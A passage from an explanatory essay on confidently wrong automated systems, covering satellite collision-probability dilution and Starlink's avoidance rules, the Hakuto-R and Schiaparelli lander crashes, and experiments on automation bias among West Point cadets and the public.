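With an uncertainty of 50 metres, the probability is low because the data are good enough to show that the satellites will miss each other. As the uncertainty grows, the probability rises to a peak at *σ* = *d*/√2 (141 metres here) and then falls. With an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, it is again well below the threshold, but only because the possible positions are spread over such a large area that few of them fall within the disc. Specialists call this probability dilution.

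At that level of uncertainty, even a predicted direct hit gives a collision probability below the threshold, so no measurement could trigger a manoeuvre unless it also reduced the uncertainty. In this example, an operator following the rule would never move the satellite if the uncertainty exceeded about 707 metres.

The last column follows from a short calculation. If two satellites are on course to collide head-on, tracking errors scatter the predicted miss distance around zero, and the chance of exceeding a threshold *T* is:

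1 − 2*σ*²*T*/*R*²

Balch and colleagues found the same pattern with a threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, above which NASA treated an event as high risk. When the uncertainty was ten times the combined radius, the threshold detected 91.2% of head-on collisions. At 20 times it detected 64.8%, and beyond about 34 times it detected none. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, 34 times is about 170 metres, which is quite an ordinary uncertainty.

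### Whether the low number is wrong

A diluted probability can still be well calibrated. Among a million close approaches with a predicted direct hit and an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, about 12 or 13 will end in a collision if the true positions are scattered as the formula assumes. This matches the calculated probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, but the operator cannot tell in advance which approaches will be the collisions. The sensor in the first section that gave every alert a confidence of 0.90 had the same limitation.

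Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows only that both cars are there can correctly say that they are probably not side by side. But that conclusion rests only on the size of the car park, and a look at the cars might easily show that they are next to each other.

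An operator makes a confident error by reading a low collision probability as a finding that the satellite is safe. With an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, the calculated chance of a miss is more than 99.998% whatever the predicted miss distance, so it provides almost no information about the specific encounter.

### The collision of 2009

On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, about 790 km above Siberia. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites, and it produced more than 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. That day SOCRATES, a free public forecasting service run by the analyst T. S. Kelso, had predicted that the two satellites would pass 584 metres apart. It had predicted closer approaches for many other pairs of objects, so this one did not stand out.

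The public orbital data behind the forecast can easily be wrong by a kilometre. For the forecast miss of 584 metres, with *σ* at 1,000 metres and *R* at 10, the formula gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵. No value of *σ* would have raised it above 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which barely reaches the usual threshold.

Poor data contributed more to the collision than the formula did, since the predicted distance was already misleading before anyone turned it into a probability. The US military had more accurate orbital data but did not routinely screen every working satellite against it until after the collision. Better tracking would have helped whichever rule Iridium had used to decide when to move.

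### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues (2019) argue that dilution is one case of a general problem. Statisticians often use a probability distribution calculated from data to describe an unknown fixed quantity, such as the true distance between two satellites. The false confidence theorem states that, for any ordinary method of this kind, there are false statements that the method is almost certain to give a high probability.

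In symbols, let *θ* be the true value, *X* the data, and Bel(*A*) the probability that the method assigns to the statement that the true value lies in a set *A*. For every *θ*, and for any *α* and *p* between 0 and 1, there is a set *A* such that:

*θ* ∉ *A* and Pr( Bel(*A*) ≥ 1 − *α* ) ≥ *p*

The outer probability, Pr, is over repeated draws of the data with *θ* held fixed. The first condition means that the statement is false, and the second means that the method is still very likely to assign it a high probability.

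The proof starts with a small region around the true value. Because the distribution has a limited height, a small enough region receives almost no probability. The statement that the true value lies outside the region therefore receives nearly all the probability, even though it is false. The argument holds for any amount of data, though with more data the region usually has to be smaller.

In most problems, a statement like this doesn't matter. A doctor estimating a drug's effect doesn't need to know that it is not within a millionth of some particular figure. The statement matters for satellites because the small region is where they collide. In the example with an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, *A* is the statement that the satellites will miss, and the method gives it a probability of more than 99.998% every time, even when they are about to hit.

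The theorem guarantees that a badly affected statement exists, but it does not prove that every probability of this kind is misleading. The analyst still has to check whether the affected statement matters. The theorem also does not show how often satellites collide after a reassuring forecast, because it takes the true position as given and describes the data that would result. A satellite operator has the data but does not know the true position.

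Balch and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about assigning probabilities to fixed unknowns. A Bayesian can accept the theorem and reply that the calculated probability is still the correct rate over many similar encounters. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that this rate cannot be used to test whether one particular pair of objects will collide. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) instead makes inferences about the miss distance itself.

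### The proposed remedy

Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen level of confidence. If the gap between the two regions is smaller than the satellites' combined radius, a collision is still plausible, and the operator should move a satellite unless better data shrink the regions in time. Worse data make the regions larger, so poor data can no longer make an encounter look safer.

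If each region extends four standard deviations, it has a 99.9% chance of containing its satellite. The rule then limits collisions to at most 0.227% of close approaches, provided that the stated uncertainties are right. This limit would hold even if every close approach were a real collision course. Almost none are, so the actual rate would be far lower.

The drawback is that the rule would require many manoeuvres. If the combined uncertainty were 2,000 metres, a simplified three-standard-deviation version would require action whenever the predicted miss distance was less than about six kilometres.

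### NASA's reply

Hejduk, Snow and Newman worked on or with the NASA programme that assesses collision risk for the agency's uncrewed satellites. They accept that a low collision probability based on poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They label this case "No Conclusion" in their summary of possible outcomes, but still recommend treating it like any other low probability and leaving the satellite where it is.

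They argue mainly that operators should presume a miss and require good evidence before moving a satellite, because a manoeuvre interrupts the satellite's work and can fail, for example if a thruster sticks. Balch's rule in effect presumes a collision until the data rule one out.

Hejduk and colleagues also compare poorly tracked objects with debris that nobody tracks. In 2019, an estimated 500,000 pieces of debris in orbit measured at least one centimetre, large enough to end most missions, but the catalogue held only about 22,000 objects. Operators already accept the risk from the other 95%. If a new radar detects some of these objects but measures them poorly, the danger has not changed, so the researchers see no reason why the detection should require a manoeuvre.

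Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, used NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023 to measure how often the alternatives would call for action. They included a compromise proposed by Salvatore Alfano, in which the analyst reduces the uncertainty used in the calculation until the collision probability peaks, then compares that peak with the threshold. The table gives the number of events per satellite per year that would call for action, judged one day before the encounter.

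| Rule | Satellites at 600–800 km | Satellites at 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated probability above 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Extra events if the peak probability is used | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Uncertainty region of three standard deviations reaches the other object | 78 | 247 |

The overlap rule would require a response every five days at the higher altitudes and on two of every three days at the lower ones. Hejduk and Snow say most operators could not or would not respond that often.

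Poor data also make a manoeuvre less effective. With an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, moving a satellite 2,000 metres away from a predicted direct hit lowers the probability only from 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. The operator would use fuel without learning anything. Additional tracking is usually more useful, and Balch and colleagues also advise gathering more data first if there is time.

NASA's case against the overlap rule is therefore convincing, but its case for ignoring dilution is weaker. The 2019 paper warned that using the peak probability would become "untenable" for many satellites as new radars enlarged the catalogue. By 2024, Hejduk and Snow had found that using the peak would add about one event per satellite per year in the higher band, and said operators could probably handle these events as exceptions.

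The comparison with untracked debris also leaves out the consequences of a collision. Of the extra events, about 70% in the higher band and 87% in the lower one involved objects whose collision would produce at least 100 fragments larger than five centimetres. A collision like the one in 2009 endangers every other satellite nearby, whereas a one-centimetre fragment mostly endangers the satellite it hits. Operators can also ask for more measurements of a large object, but they cannot do anything about an untracked fragment.

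A sensible procedure would combine the two positions. If the calculated probability is low but its peak exceeds the threshold, the software should label the result inconclusive and request more tracking. The operator could still decide not to move the satellite, but would know that the data were too poor to show it was safe.

Hejduk and Snow also describe a method for judging any rule over a satellite's lifetime, based on work by Sweetser and colleagues. The method multiplies the lifetime risk from trackable objects by the share of real collision courses that the rule would miss. If the risk without any avoidance is 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the rule catches 90% of collision courses, the remaining risk is 4 × 10⁻⁵. This method would settle more of the dispute than the theorem can, because it compares a rule's benefit with the number of manoeuvres the rule requires.

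### How Starlink decides when to move

SpaceX operates more than 11,000 Starlink satellites, which avoid collisions automatically. In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) gave its collision-probability threshold for manoeuvring as 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 330 times lower than the usual one. The company also uses rules based on miss distance.

Starlink's low threshold largely removes the problem of dilution. In the example with an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, a predicted direct hit has a probability about 40 times the threshold. A satellite would move for any predicted miss of less than about 5.5 km, and the threshold would catch nearly 98% of real head-on collisions, compared with none at 10⁻⁴. Dilution would keep the probability of a predicted direct hit below Starlink's threshold only if the uncertainty exceeded about 13 km.

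Balch and colleagues object that no single threshold gives a consistent detection rate, because the rate depends on the quality of the data. This is true, but a low enough threshold can keep the rate high across the uncertainties operators usually face. When the uncertainty is 2,000 metres, Starlink's threshold behaves much like an overlap rule with 2.7 standard deviations.

The drawback is a large number of manoeuvres. The table combines SpaceX's latest report with earlier figures from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

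| Six months to the end of | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The vast majority of these manoeuvres responded to encounters that would have ended harmlessly anyway. If every manoeuvre in the latest period had responded to a collision probability of exactly 3 × 10⁻⁷, doing nothing would have led to an average of 0.06 collisions, although some of the probabilities were presumably much higher. De Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during the period to May 2025, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

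The newer Starlink satellites averaged about 46 manoeuvres a year each, more than half of the 78 events that NASA's analysts considered unworkable at 600–800 km. The burden of a cautious rule evidently depends on the satellite, since a company that designs a large fleet for frequent automatic manoeuvres can tolerate many more false alarms than a scientific mission that has to stop observing for each manoeuvre.

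### When another operator does not share its plans

A low threshold cannot correct a forecast that omits a planned manoeuvre. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator was not sharing its predicted path. Until five hours before the encounter, the satellites were forecast to miss each other by about 9,000 metres, with "zero probability of collision". The other satellite then manoeuvred, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres.

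The first forecast was a confident error of a different kind from dilution. Its stated uncertainty covered how well the software could follow a satellite that kept to its path, but not the chance that an operator would decide to change course. With *σ* at 500 metres, a miss of 9,000 metres gives a collision probability below 10⁻⁷⁰, which is too low to trigger a warning at any usable threshold. After the manoeuvre, with *σ* at 141 metres and *R* at 10 metres, a predicted miss of 60 metres would give a probability of about 1 in 440.

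SpaceX detected the change with Stargaze, a system that observes passing objects using nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras its satellites normally use for orientation. Stargaze calculated the new path, and within an hour of detection the Starlink satellite had planned a manoeuvre to avoid the other satellite. SpaceX suggests that the outcome might have been worse if the response had required human approval. Its account is stronger evidence for fast detection than for removing human approval. If Stargaze detected the change as quickly as SpaceX implies, around four hours remained, enough time for a person to approve a prepared manoeuvre. Approving every manoeuvre would be harder across a fleet that makes more than 1,100 a day.

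SpaceX did not name the other satellite. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) reports a scare in December 2025, when a Chinese satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre near a Starlink satellite. This may be the same event that SpaceX described.

The problem continued in 2026. SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches over six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). That is about 900 a day, although most were probably not dangerous. Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites during the year, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Chinese and Russian organisations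 are especially secretive, but that some in the United States, Europe and Japan also withhold data. In October 2025, however, NASA and China coordinated to avoid a collision for the first time.

Shared data can also be wrong. SpaceX told the regulator that some operators publish physically impossible paths and that others understate their uncertainties. In the first table, reporting an uncertainty of 50 metres when it was really 141 would reduce the calculated probability from 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. That is below the usual threshold, so operators using it would miss the danger, but it is still above Starlink's threshold. The overlap rule is also vulnerable, because a region drawn too small may not contain the satellite.

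SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators free of charge in August 2026. The service gives them an independent check on published flight paths, but the check is incomplete because Stargaze does not track every object in the public catalogues, according to Starlink's *Stargaze* documentation.

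### When two automated fleets meet

Two satellites can both respond correctly to the same warning and still move into each other's path. Newman describes this risk for NASA's Starling mission, four small satellites that flew at the same altitude as Starlink. Both fleets manoeuvred automatically, so NASA developed a prototype that screened each manoeuvre in near-real time before the satellite carried it out. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues conclude in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that existing screening is adequate for automated fleets unless they are close to one another.

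Operators can also assign responsibility in advance. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX and that operator usually agree that the visiting satellite will manoeuvre first, well before the encounter, and that the Starlink satellite will manoeuvre later if any risk remains. Neither operator then has to guess what the other is doing.

Oktenli argues more broadly that a machine should not be allowed to move solely because a probability exceeds a threshold. He would let software make small, reversible corrections within agreed limits, and reduce its authority when data are old or uncertain. This would prevent some unnecessary manoeuvres, but dilution causes the opposite failure, in which the software does not act because the calculated probability is too low. Reducing its authority would not fix that, so Oktenli's proposal that the software keep requesting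 observations is more important here.

### Machine learning and collision forecasts

Machine learning has so far helped less than might be expected. In 2019 ESA released several years of conjunction data messages and held a competition to predict the risk estimate in the final message before each encounter, using the messages available up to two days beforehand. The organisers later reported that most entrants did worse than a simple baseline that repeated the latest available estimate. High-risk encounters were rare in the data, so the models had few examples of the cases that mattered most.

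There were no collisions to learn from, so the competition's models had to predict the final calculated risk. That figure could still be low because tracking was poor, and even a model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce the false reassurance.

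## The Hakuto-R lander that rejected a correct altitude reading, 2023

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed in 2023 after its software gave so much weight to its own altitude estimate that it discarded a correct measurement. This mistake was nearly the opposite of the one in satellite tracking, where a large stated uncertainty can make a real danger look small. ispace had hoped the lander would make the first commercial Moon landing. The lander was autonomous, and its software followed fixed rules that engineers had written, with no machine learning.

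### The descent on 26 April

ispace (2023) reconstructed the failure from flight data within a month. The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japanese time. According to SpaceNews, its computer had two sources for its altitude. A laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground, and an inertial measurement unit sensed the lander's own movements, from which the computer calculated how far it had descended. At first the two agreed.

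The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas, a crater more than 80 km wide, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The rangefinder correctly showed a sharp rise in altitude. The inertial unit measures only the lander's motion, so it could not register the drop. The software treated the gap between the two altitudes as a sign that the rangefinder had failed, and ignored its readings from then on.

The rest of the descent went as planned, but about 5 km too high. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second in an upright position, and at about 1:43, the scheduled landing time, its computer estimated its altitude as zero. The lander kept descending at about the same speed with its engine running. At that speed, it would have needed some 83 minutes to reach the surface, and each minute of near-hovering in lunar gravity uses as much fuel as changing the lander's speed by 97 metres per second.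 The fuel ran out, and the lander fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second.

The crater rim accounts for only 3 km of the 5 km error, and ispace's analysis does not explain the rest. The remainder may have come from drift, because small errors in an inertial unit add up and the computer no longer had a rangefinder reading to correct them.

Early news reports were wrong about the altitude too. Scientific American's *Japanese Moon Landing Attempt Falls Short as Spacecraft Goes Silent* reported that the lander lost contact 80 metres above the surface. That figure probably came from the lander's estimate or from the animation ispace was streaming.

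### How a navigation filter rejects a measurement

Spacecraft commonly combine their sensors with a Kalman filter, a program that repeats two steps. It predicts the next measurement from the craft's estimated position and motion, then uses the difference between the prediction and the actual measurement to correct the estimate. Before making the correction, it can test whether the measurement is plausible. For a single altitude reading, the filter rejects the measurement if:

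|*z* − *ẑ*| > *k*·√*S*

Here *z* is the measured altitude and *ẑ* is the altitude the filter predicted. *S* is the predicted variance of the difference between them, so √*S* is the typical size of that difference. The filter accepts differences up to *k* times that size, where *k* is a constant, often 3. *S* is the sum of the variance of the filter's own estimate and the variance of the sensor's noise.

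In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) give a squared version of this test that can handle several measurements at once. They consider it essential in the extended Kalman filter, the type most used for spacecraft, because a very large difference invalidates the approximations behind the correction step.

If *S* is accurate and the errors follow a bell curve, a limit of *k* = 3 rejects only about one good reading in 370. But *S* depends on the filter's estimate of its own accuracy, which can be overconfident, as a neural network's confidence scores can. If the real differences are typically three times as large as the filter assumes, the same limit rejects 32% of good readings.

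ispace described its rule in words and gave no formula, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the filter's altitude estimate has a typical error of 40 metres and the rangefinder one of 30 metres. Then √*S* is 50 metres (√(40² + 30²)), and with *k* = 3 the limit is 150 metres. Just past the crater rim, the filter predicts 5,000 metres and the rangefinder reads 8,000. The difference is 60 times its typical size, which would be practically impossible if the sensor were working and the ground were level. The test has no way to consider that the ground has dropped.

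Engineers could deal with the drop in two ways, by telling the filter to expect unknown terrain or by giving it a map.

| What the filter allows for | √*S* | Limit (*k* = 3) | Difference at the rim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground | 50 m | 150 m | 3,000 m | Rejects a correct reading |
| Unknown terrain, typically varying by 1,500 m | 1,501 m | 4,502 m | 3,000 m | Accepts it |
| A terrain map with a typical error of 100 m | 112 m | 335 m | About 100 m | Accepts it |

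With the wider limit, the filter would also accept readings from a broken rangefinder that was wrong by 4 km. The map is better because it corrects the prediction, so the limit can stay narrow.

Once a filter starts rejecting a sensor, it may not stop. Its uncertainty should grow while it has no measurements to correct its estimate, until the limit is wide enough to accept the sensor's readings again. In the level-ground example, this would take 16 minutes if the typical error of the estimate grew by one metre per second. Carpenter and D'Souza advise designers to let operators reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its position estimate, and to provide a command that makes the filter accept a measurement regardless of the test.

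### The late change of landing site

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the purpose of the rejection rule was "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The rule would probably have caused no trouble at the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters.

ispace changed the site after the critical design review of February 2021, the point at which engineers normally settle a spacecraft's detailed design. Ujiie told reporters that the company wanted to get the most out of the mission for itself and its paying customers. He also suggested that ispace had not tested the change enough before the launch in December 2022.

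The company admitted that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. Courthouse News reports that they did not include the new site's terrain at all. Simulated landings on a plain could not show how the software would handle a crater rim, however many succeeded, because the simulation made the same assumption about the ground as the software it was testing. Orbiters had mapped the Moon's relief years earlier, so the information needed to expose the problem was available.

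Draper, an American engineering company, had developed the landing software, but ispace accepted the blame, which Ujiie linked to the requirements ispace had given Draper. This seems fair, because a contractor can test software against its requirements and still miss a hazard they omit.

### ESA's Schiaparelli lander, 2016

ESA lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars on 19 October 2016, also after a conflict between an altimeter and an inertial unit. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of ESA's inquiry, describes the sequence:

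1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure. The unit raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit.
2. While the flag stayed up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The error in its calculated orientation reached about 165 degrees, which meant that the lander was almost upside down.
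3. The radar altimeter correctly measured the distance to the ground. To convert this distance to a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's supposed angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become a height of −3.9 km.
4. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial unit failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it, and combined its readings with the wrong orientation.
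5. Since the calculated altitude was below zero, the software released the parachute and shut down the thrusters after three seconds.

The thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km.

| | Hakuto-R | Schiaparelli |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter reading | Correct | Correct |
| Source of the error | Prediction omitted a 3 km drop in the ground | Orientation wrong by 165 degrees |
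| Response to the conflict | Ignored the altimeter | Used the altimeter with the wrong orientation |
| Calculated altitude | Zero | Below zero |
| Real altitude | About 5 km | About 3.7 km |
| Speed at impact | Over 100 m/s | About 150 m/s |

The two landers had opposite rules for handling the conflict, but both rules rested on the assumption that a faulty altimeter must be the cause. The ESA inquiry found that Schiaparelli's designers had not considered that a wrong orientation could be the cause. Yet the radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down.

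The inquiry recommended simple plausibility checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a fall from 3.7 km to below ground within one second. It thought Schiaparelli might still have landed if the software had used the radar to work out which way was down.

A similar check might have helped Hakuto-R. If a lander keeps descending at 1 metre per second for a minute after its estimated altitude reaches zero, the estimate should put it 60 metres underground. The software could have treated this as proof that the estimate was wrong and started using the rangefinder again, although the lander would also have needed enough fuel for the last 5 km.

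### Why people could check only before the flight

Nobody on Earth could have saved Schiaparelli once its descent began. The descent took six minutes, and a radio signal from Mars took almost ten at the time, so the lander had crashed before the first signal from the descent reached Earth.

A signal takes only about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so distance alone did not rule out sending a command to Hakuto-R, which stayed in contact until the crash. But the landing was automatic, and controllers would have had to realise within minutes that the altitude reading the software had rejected was correct. They would also have needed a tested command to restore it, and ispace has not described one. A person could realistically have caught the error only before the descent, by questioning the rule for rejecting readings or the simulations.

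The ESA inquiry shows how such checks can fail. Schiaparelli's main contractor believed the inertial unit's flag would stay up for only 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured this when the unit was delivered, and the flag stayed up for much longer. The project's own simulations had shown that the lander could turn at 150 degrees per second. At that rate, 15 milliseconds adds about two degrees of error and a full second adds 150. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

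ESA had also run many simulated descents with randomly varied conditions, but all of them used a parachute model that left out some of the violent motion at supersonic speed. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the descent with its own more detailed model, and in many of the runs the lander turned too fast for the inertial unit to measure. This independent check would have been far more useful before launch. Tolker-Nielsen recommended that the laboratory review the parachute model for ESA's next Mars lander.

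Tight funding and deadlines also weakened the preparation. The project was constantly short of money, so it dropped its backup electronics, and missing the 2016 launch window would have meant a 26-month wait for the next. The inquiry found that this pressure had "opened the door for undue shortcuts" in how the lander detected and handled faults.

A successful landing would not have proved that these checks were adequate. Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, said that if the inertial unit had stayed within its range, ESA would probably never have found the other weaknesses. Likewise, if Hakuto-R had landed on the plain, ispace might have kept the rejection rule for a later mission to rougher ground.

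### What ispace changed, and the crash of 2025

ispace promised to revise the software and to simulate a wider range of landing conditions. For its second mission it kept the same lander design, as SpaceNews reports, but chose a site in Mare Frigoris, one of the Moon's lava plains. Ujiie said before the landing that the company had modified the software and "carefully selected how to approach the landing site", according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*.

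The second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025 for a different reason. ispace (2025) traced the crash to the laser rangefinder itself, which provided valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down in time. The readings became correct only about 1 km above the surface, according to Moon Monday. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that Resilience was 193 metres up and descending at 42 metres per second in the last data that reached Earth. At that speed, it was less than five seconds from impact.

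ispace found no error in how its staff had installed the rangefinder, and concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. It was a different model from the one on the first mission, because the manufacturer had discontinued that one.

Company officials said the software changes made after the first crash had worked, according to *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). The flight data may well show that the software was not at fault this time, but the mission was a weak test of the earlier problem because the lander did not cross a large step in the terrain with a working rangefinder. Ujiie also pointed out that Resilience came down very close to its target, which is evidence of good horizontal navigation but little evidence of how the software handles conflicting altitudes.

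In 2025 the rangefinder did fail, the kind of fault the 2023 rule was meant to handle. But rejecting a bad reading alone would not have saved Resilience, because the lander had no other instrument to measure its height above the ground. A second altimeter of a different type could have helped on both missions, by confirming the correct reading in 2023 and replacing the missing one in 2025.

After the second crash, ispace planned to reconsider its choice of landing sensors and expand its testing, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million). It also commissioned an outside review, which delivered seven recommendations in March 2026, according to ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026).

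The third mission will use a larger lander, ULTRA, with a launch planned for 2028. In November 2026 ispace completed a preliminary design review of the whole lander, as sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026) reports. The review examined how a switch to a different main engine affected the lander's mass, power and ability to manoeuvre. ispace checked this change before starting the detailed design, whereas it had changed the first mission's landing site after the critical design review, a stage ULTRA has yet to reach.

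## Experiments on whether people catch a confident wrong recommendation

Nobody could question the Hakuto-R lander's altitude estimate during the descent, but most of the other systems had a person who was supposed to catch their mistakes. Accidents are a poor guide to how often people catch them, because investigators mostly study the errors that nobody caught. In an experiment, researchers can choose which recommendations are wrong and count how many people follow them.

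In simulations of a spacecraft's life-support system, the share of people who missed an error ranged from under 5% to 80%, depending partly on whether they had already seen the system fail in the same way.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Participants judged by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice pictures, without a time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten test pictures. Five of these were easier, with enough detail visible to find the answer. The other five were harder, and some hid one feature completely.

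After most answers, participants received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They call these descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", although the adviser never gave a confidence score. The advice was wrong roughly half the time under either description.

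Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice contradicted their first answer in about half of those rounds, so if they changed only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. Describing an AI as well tested raised the rate of changes by 1.7 percentage points, and showing a harder picture raised it by 3.5 points.

Changing an answer after AI advice is not necessarily a sign of automation bias, because someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from an apparently trained adviser. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

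Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI followed it most. The predicted rate at which participants changed their answers was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The fall to 16% is less certain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

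### The repeat with West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
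| Answers changed, according to the chart | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Chart: adviser described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Chart: adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The rates in the chart are about half those in the summary tables, and the paper does not explain why. Counting the rounds without advice would lower the rates by only about a ninth. The advice was wrong in half the rounds, so the chart may count only one kind of change, such as changes made after wrong advice. In both the chart and the tables, cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public.

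The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to matched members of the public. The researchers see this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability. That is generally sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate. It may also offer little protection against confident errors in service, since military systems have usually passed some tests before anyone relies on them.

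The cadets' response to the description may also reflect their skill at the task more than their military training. In the nine-country survey, people with the best practice scores changed their answer about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to people with low scores.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

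The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier pictures with AI advice. They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because the total includes trials in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

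Even these figures probably understate how often people gave up a right answer. The researchers say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals seem to include trials in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice. With AI advice in four rounds out of nine, 702 people seeing five easier pictures each would produce about 1,560 trials with advice of either kind, close to the 1,592 the paper reports. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice contradicted 77% of the cadets' answers and 52% of the public's. The cadets would then have given up a right answer in about 11% of these disagreements and the public in about 35%.

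The same problem affects the study's finding on algorithm aversion. The researchers classed about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice, and concluded that cadets were no more willing than the public to accept a correction. But only about half of the trials had correct advice, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected about 90% of it. In most of these "rejections", the participant probably already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so the study is weak evidence about algorithm aversion.

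### Whether training explains the cadets' result

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason. The evidence that cadets had a lower error rate is convincing, because the gap is large and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The explanation is less certain, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

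Differences in skill are an obvious alternative explanation. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures with two possible answers each are a crude measure of ability. Someone who guessed every time would have a 19% chance of getting at least four right. The cadets may also have tried harder, since the director of a compulsory course invited them and offered a small bonus towards their marks.

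The cadets were about as cautious with human advice as with AI advice, changing their answer in 6.1% of cases after advice from a human analyst and 6.5% after advice from an AI. They were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people, but the similar rates suggest that trust in their own answers mattered more than this doubt.

The two groups also took the test three years apart. The public answered in 2022, when young people had less experience of AI and its mistakes. The researchers reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI and that the average person's understanding has probably changed little. Understanding may have changed little across the whole population, but that is harder to assume for students in their early twenties. The public sample also came from nine countries, whereas all the cadets attended one American academy. A new survey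 of American students who are not cadets would help separate the effect of West Point from these differences.

Nothing serious depended on the answers, so the experiment cannot show how the cadets would behave with lives at stake. Participants also chose an answer before seeing the advice, which made independent judgement easier than it often is in service. The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado, for example, saw the software's classification first.

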